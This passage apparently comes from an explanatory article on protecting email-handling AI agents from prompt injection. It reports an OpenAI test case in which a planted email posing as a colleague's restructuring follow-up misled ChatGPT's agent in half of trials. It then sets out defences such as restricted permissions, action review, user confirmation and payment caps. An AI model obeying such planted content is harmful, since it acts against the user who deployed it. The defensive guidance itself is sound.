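Screening incoming messages isn't enough to prevent such harm. OpenAI describes a planted email that resembled a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring. In 2025, the attack worked in 50% of tests on ChatGPT when the user made one particular request. OpenAI says screening systems don't usually catch such fully developed attacks.

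The deployer should therefore start by removing powers that the task doesn't need. The agent can read email and draft replies, but the user should be the one to press "send". The agent shouldn't be able to delete messages in bulk or give outside programs access to the user's account. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode already gives company administrators this kind of control over apps. The browser should stay logged out unless a task needs an account, and then it should reach only the sites relevant to that task. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also advises users to give specific instructions, because broad ones make it easier for hidden content to influence the agent.

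For the actions the agent is still allowed to take, the software should check links, scan outgoing data and have a separate model review each action that changes or sends something. It should ask the user to confirm only payments, messages and other actions that are hard to undo. The user also needs a stop button that works from her phone and a log of what the agent did.

Even with all these checks, the agent shouldn't pay every invoice that arrives by email, because paying a convincing false invoice looks like what the user asked it to do. A company could set its payment software to let the agent pay only known suppliers, up to a fixed amount, and send all other invoices to a person. The limit would cap the loss from a false invoice that got past every check.
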